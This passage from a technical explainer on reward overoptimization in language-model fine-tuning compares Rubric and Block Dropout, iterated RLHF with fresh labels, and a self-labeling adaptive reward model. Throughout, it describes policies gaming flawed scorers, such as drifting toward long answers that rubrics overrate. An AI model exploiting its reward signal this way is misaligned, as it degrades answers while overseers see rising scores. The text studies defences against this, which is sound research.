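| 8 billion | +1.0 | +2.0 | +6.4 | +7.0 |
| 4 billion | +0.7 | +3.0 | +5.3 | +2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | +1.7 | 0.0 | +2.4 | +3.4 |

The reward on training prompts barely changed. In the 8-billion-parameter medical runs, a dropout rate of 60% did slightly worse than no dropout, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good.

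Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it, so it is most useful to developers who can't tell when to stop training. In the 8-billion-parameter science runs, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak to the end without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. The peaks were close, at 67.5% without dropout and 69.8% with it. The best checkpoint from the run without dropout was therefore much better than the final checkpoint from the run with dropout, which scored about 53%.

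### Near-duplicate criteria

Many rubrics reward the same thing several times. One medical rubric, about an elbow injury in small children, has several differently worded criteria that reward stating the same age range. If three criteria are equivalent and each has an independent 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5% of the time. The rest of the time, at least one remains, and a shortcut that satisfies them still earns some reward.

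Block Dropout leaves out similar criteria together. Before training, Yang and colleagues grouped the most similarly worded criteria in each rubric into blocks. Dropping a block removes every copy of a shared requirement at once, so in the example the requirement disappears half the time. At the same 50% rate, Block Dropout beat ordinary Rubric Dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six combinations of subject and policy size.

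The smaller gains are uncertain because nearly every setting had only one run. Yang and colleagues did train the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with each kind of dropout. The two runs with ordinary dropout had late scores of 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for the run without dropout. The 3.0-point gain in the table comes from the better run, and the other run had no gain.

The 2.8-point advantage for Block Dropout comes from a comparison with the worse run. The advantage is about 0.9 points when averaged over both runs of each kind. The gains of 6 to 7 points in science are harder to attribute to chance, but they also need replication.

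### New labels on new outputs

Unlike the methods above, iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) updates the scorer using outputs the policy has learned to produce. People label new pairs of answers from the current policy, and developers train a new reward model on those labels and optimize the policy against it. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that a reward model trained only on the starting policy's outputs has few high-quality answers to learn from, so it becomes unreliable at high scores. Repeating the process helps, but it is slow and expensive.

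Wolf and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter policy in four rounds. In each round, they collected 1,000 new comparisons, labeled by a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead of people, and trained small proxy reward models on them. Their KL penalty had a weight of only 0.0001, so the policies could move hundreds of nats from the original policy. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at large distances, provided that each round restarted from the original policy.

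Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds. A small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth in every version of the method tested.

Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best. Part of the improvement came from having more data, since the last reward model had four times as much as the first. But training on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also prevented the collapse, so more data can't explain the whole improvement. The first-round models were probably unusually weak, because Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Developers who start with a good reward model might therefore gain less from each round.

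The starting point for each round of RL also mattered. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by returning to the original fine-tuned policy every time. When they continued from the latest policy, it drifted again in the second round and never recovered, even with new reward models. By then its outputs had become less varied, so RL had fewer alternatives to reinforce. Starting from a mixture of the old and new policies' weights gave steady improvement but couldn't correct runs that had drifted badly. Restarting is safer, but it discards real progress along with the shortcuts.

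R2M, the adaptive reward model from Huang and colleagues that raised win rates in the comparison described earlier, does not need new labels. After each policy update, the method pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and treats the first as preferred and the second as rejected. It then updates only a small part of the reward model, including the component that takes the policy's hidden states as input.

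The hidden states add new information, but the labels don't, because the reward model produces them itself. If it already overrates long answers, it will tend to label them as preferred and learn the same mistake again. Human labelers could correct the mistake.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Averaging scorers works well against random error. In the earlier example where noise had twice the standard deviation of quality, best-of-16 gave an expected quality of 0.8. Averaging five scorers with independent errors would raise it to 1.3. Stopping early helps little in this case, because independent light-tailed noise slows improvement without reversing it.

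Averaging several scorers or taking their lowest score doesn't correct an error they all share. Rubric Dropout doesn't help much if the judge is too generous on every criterion. The scorer needs to be checked against something that makes different errors, such as a stronger judge, a program's tests or a person. Until someone finds the error, a chi-squared penalty can limit the damage if the outputs that exploit it were rare before fine-tuning.

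A stale scorer needs to be retrained on the policy's current outputs. For a reward model, this requires new labels for those outputs. A discriminator is cheaper to keep up to date because it needs no annotators.

Drift is hardest to limit when the rubric omits a criterion that matters. In the strong-judge runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, accurate grading still produced long answers that the panel liked less, because almost nothing in the rubrics rewarded being concise. Collecting more labels with the same rubric, or using an ensemble of judges that share it, would repeat the omission. Someone has to compare whole answers without the rubric, identify what has become worse, and add a criterion for it to the reward. Until then, early stopping and distance penalties can only reduce the loss of quality.
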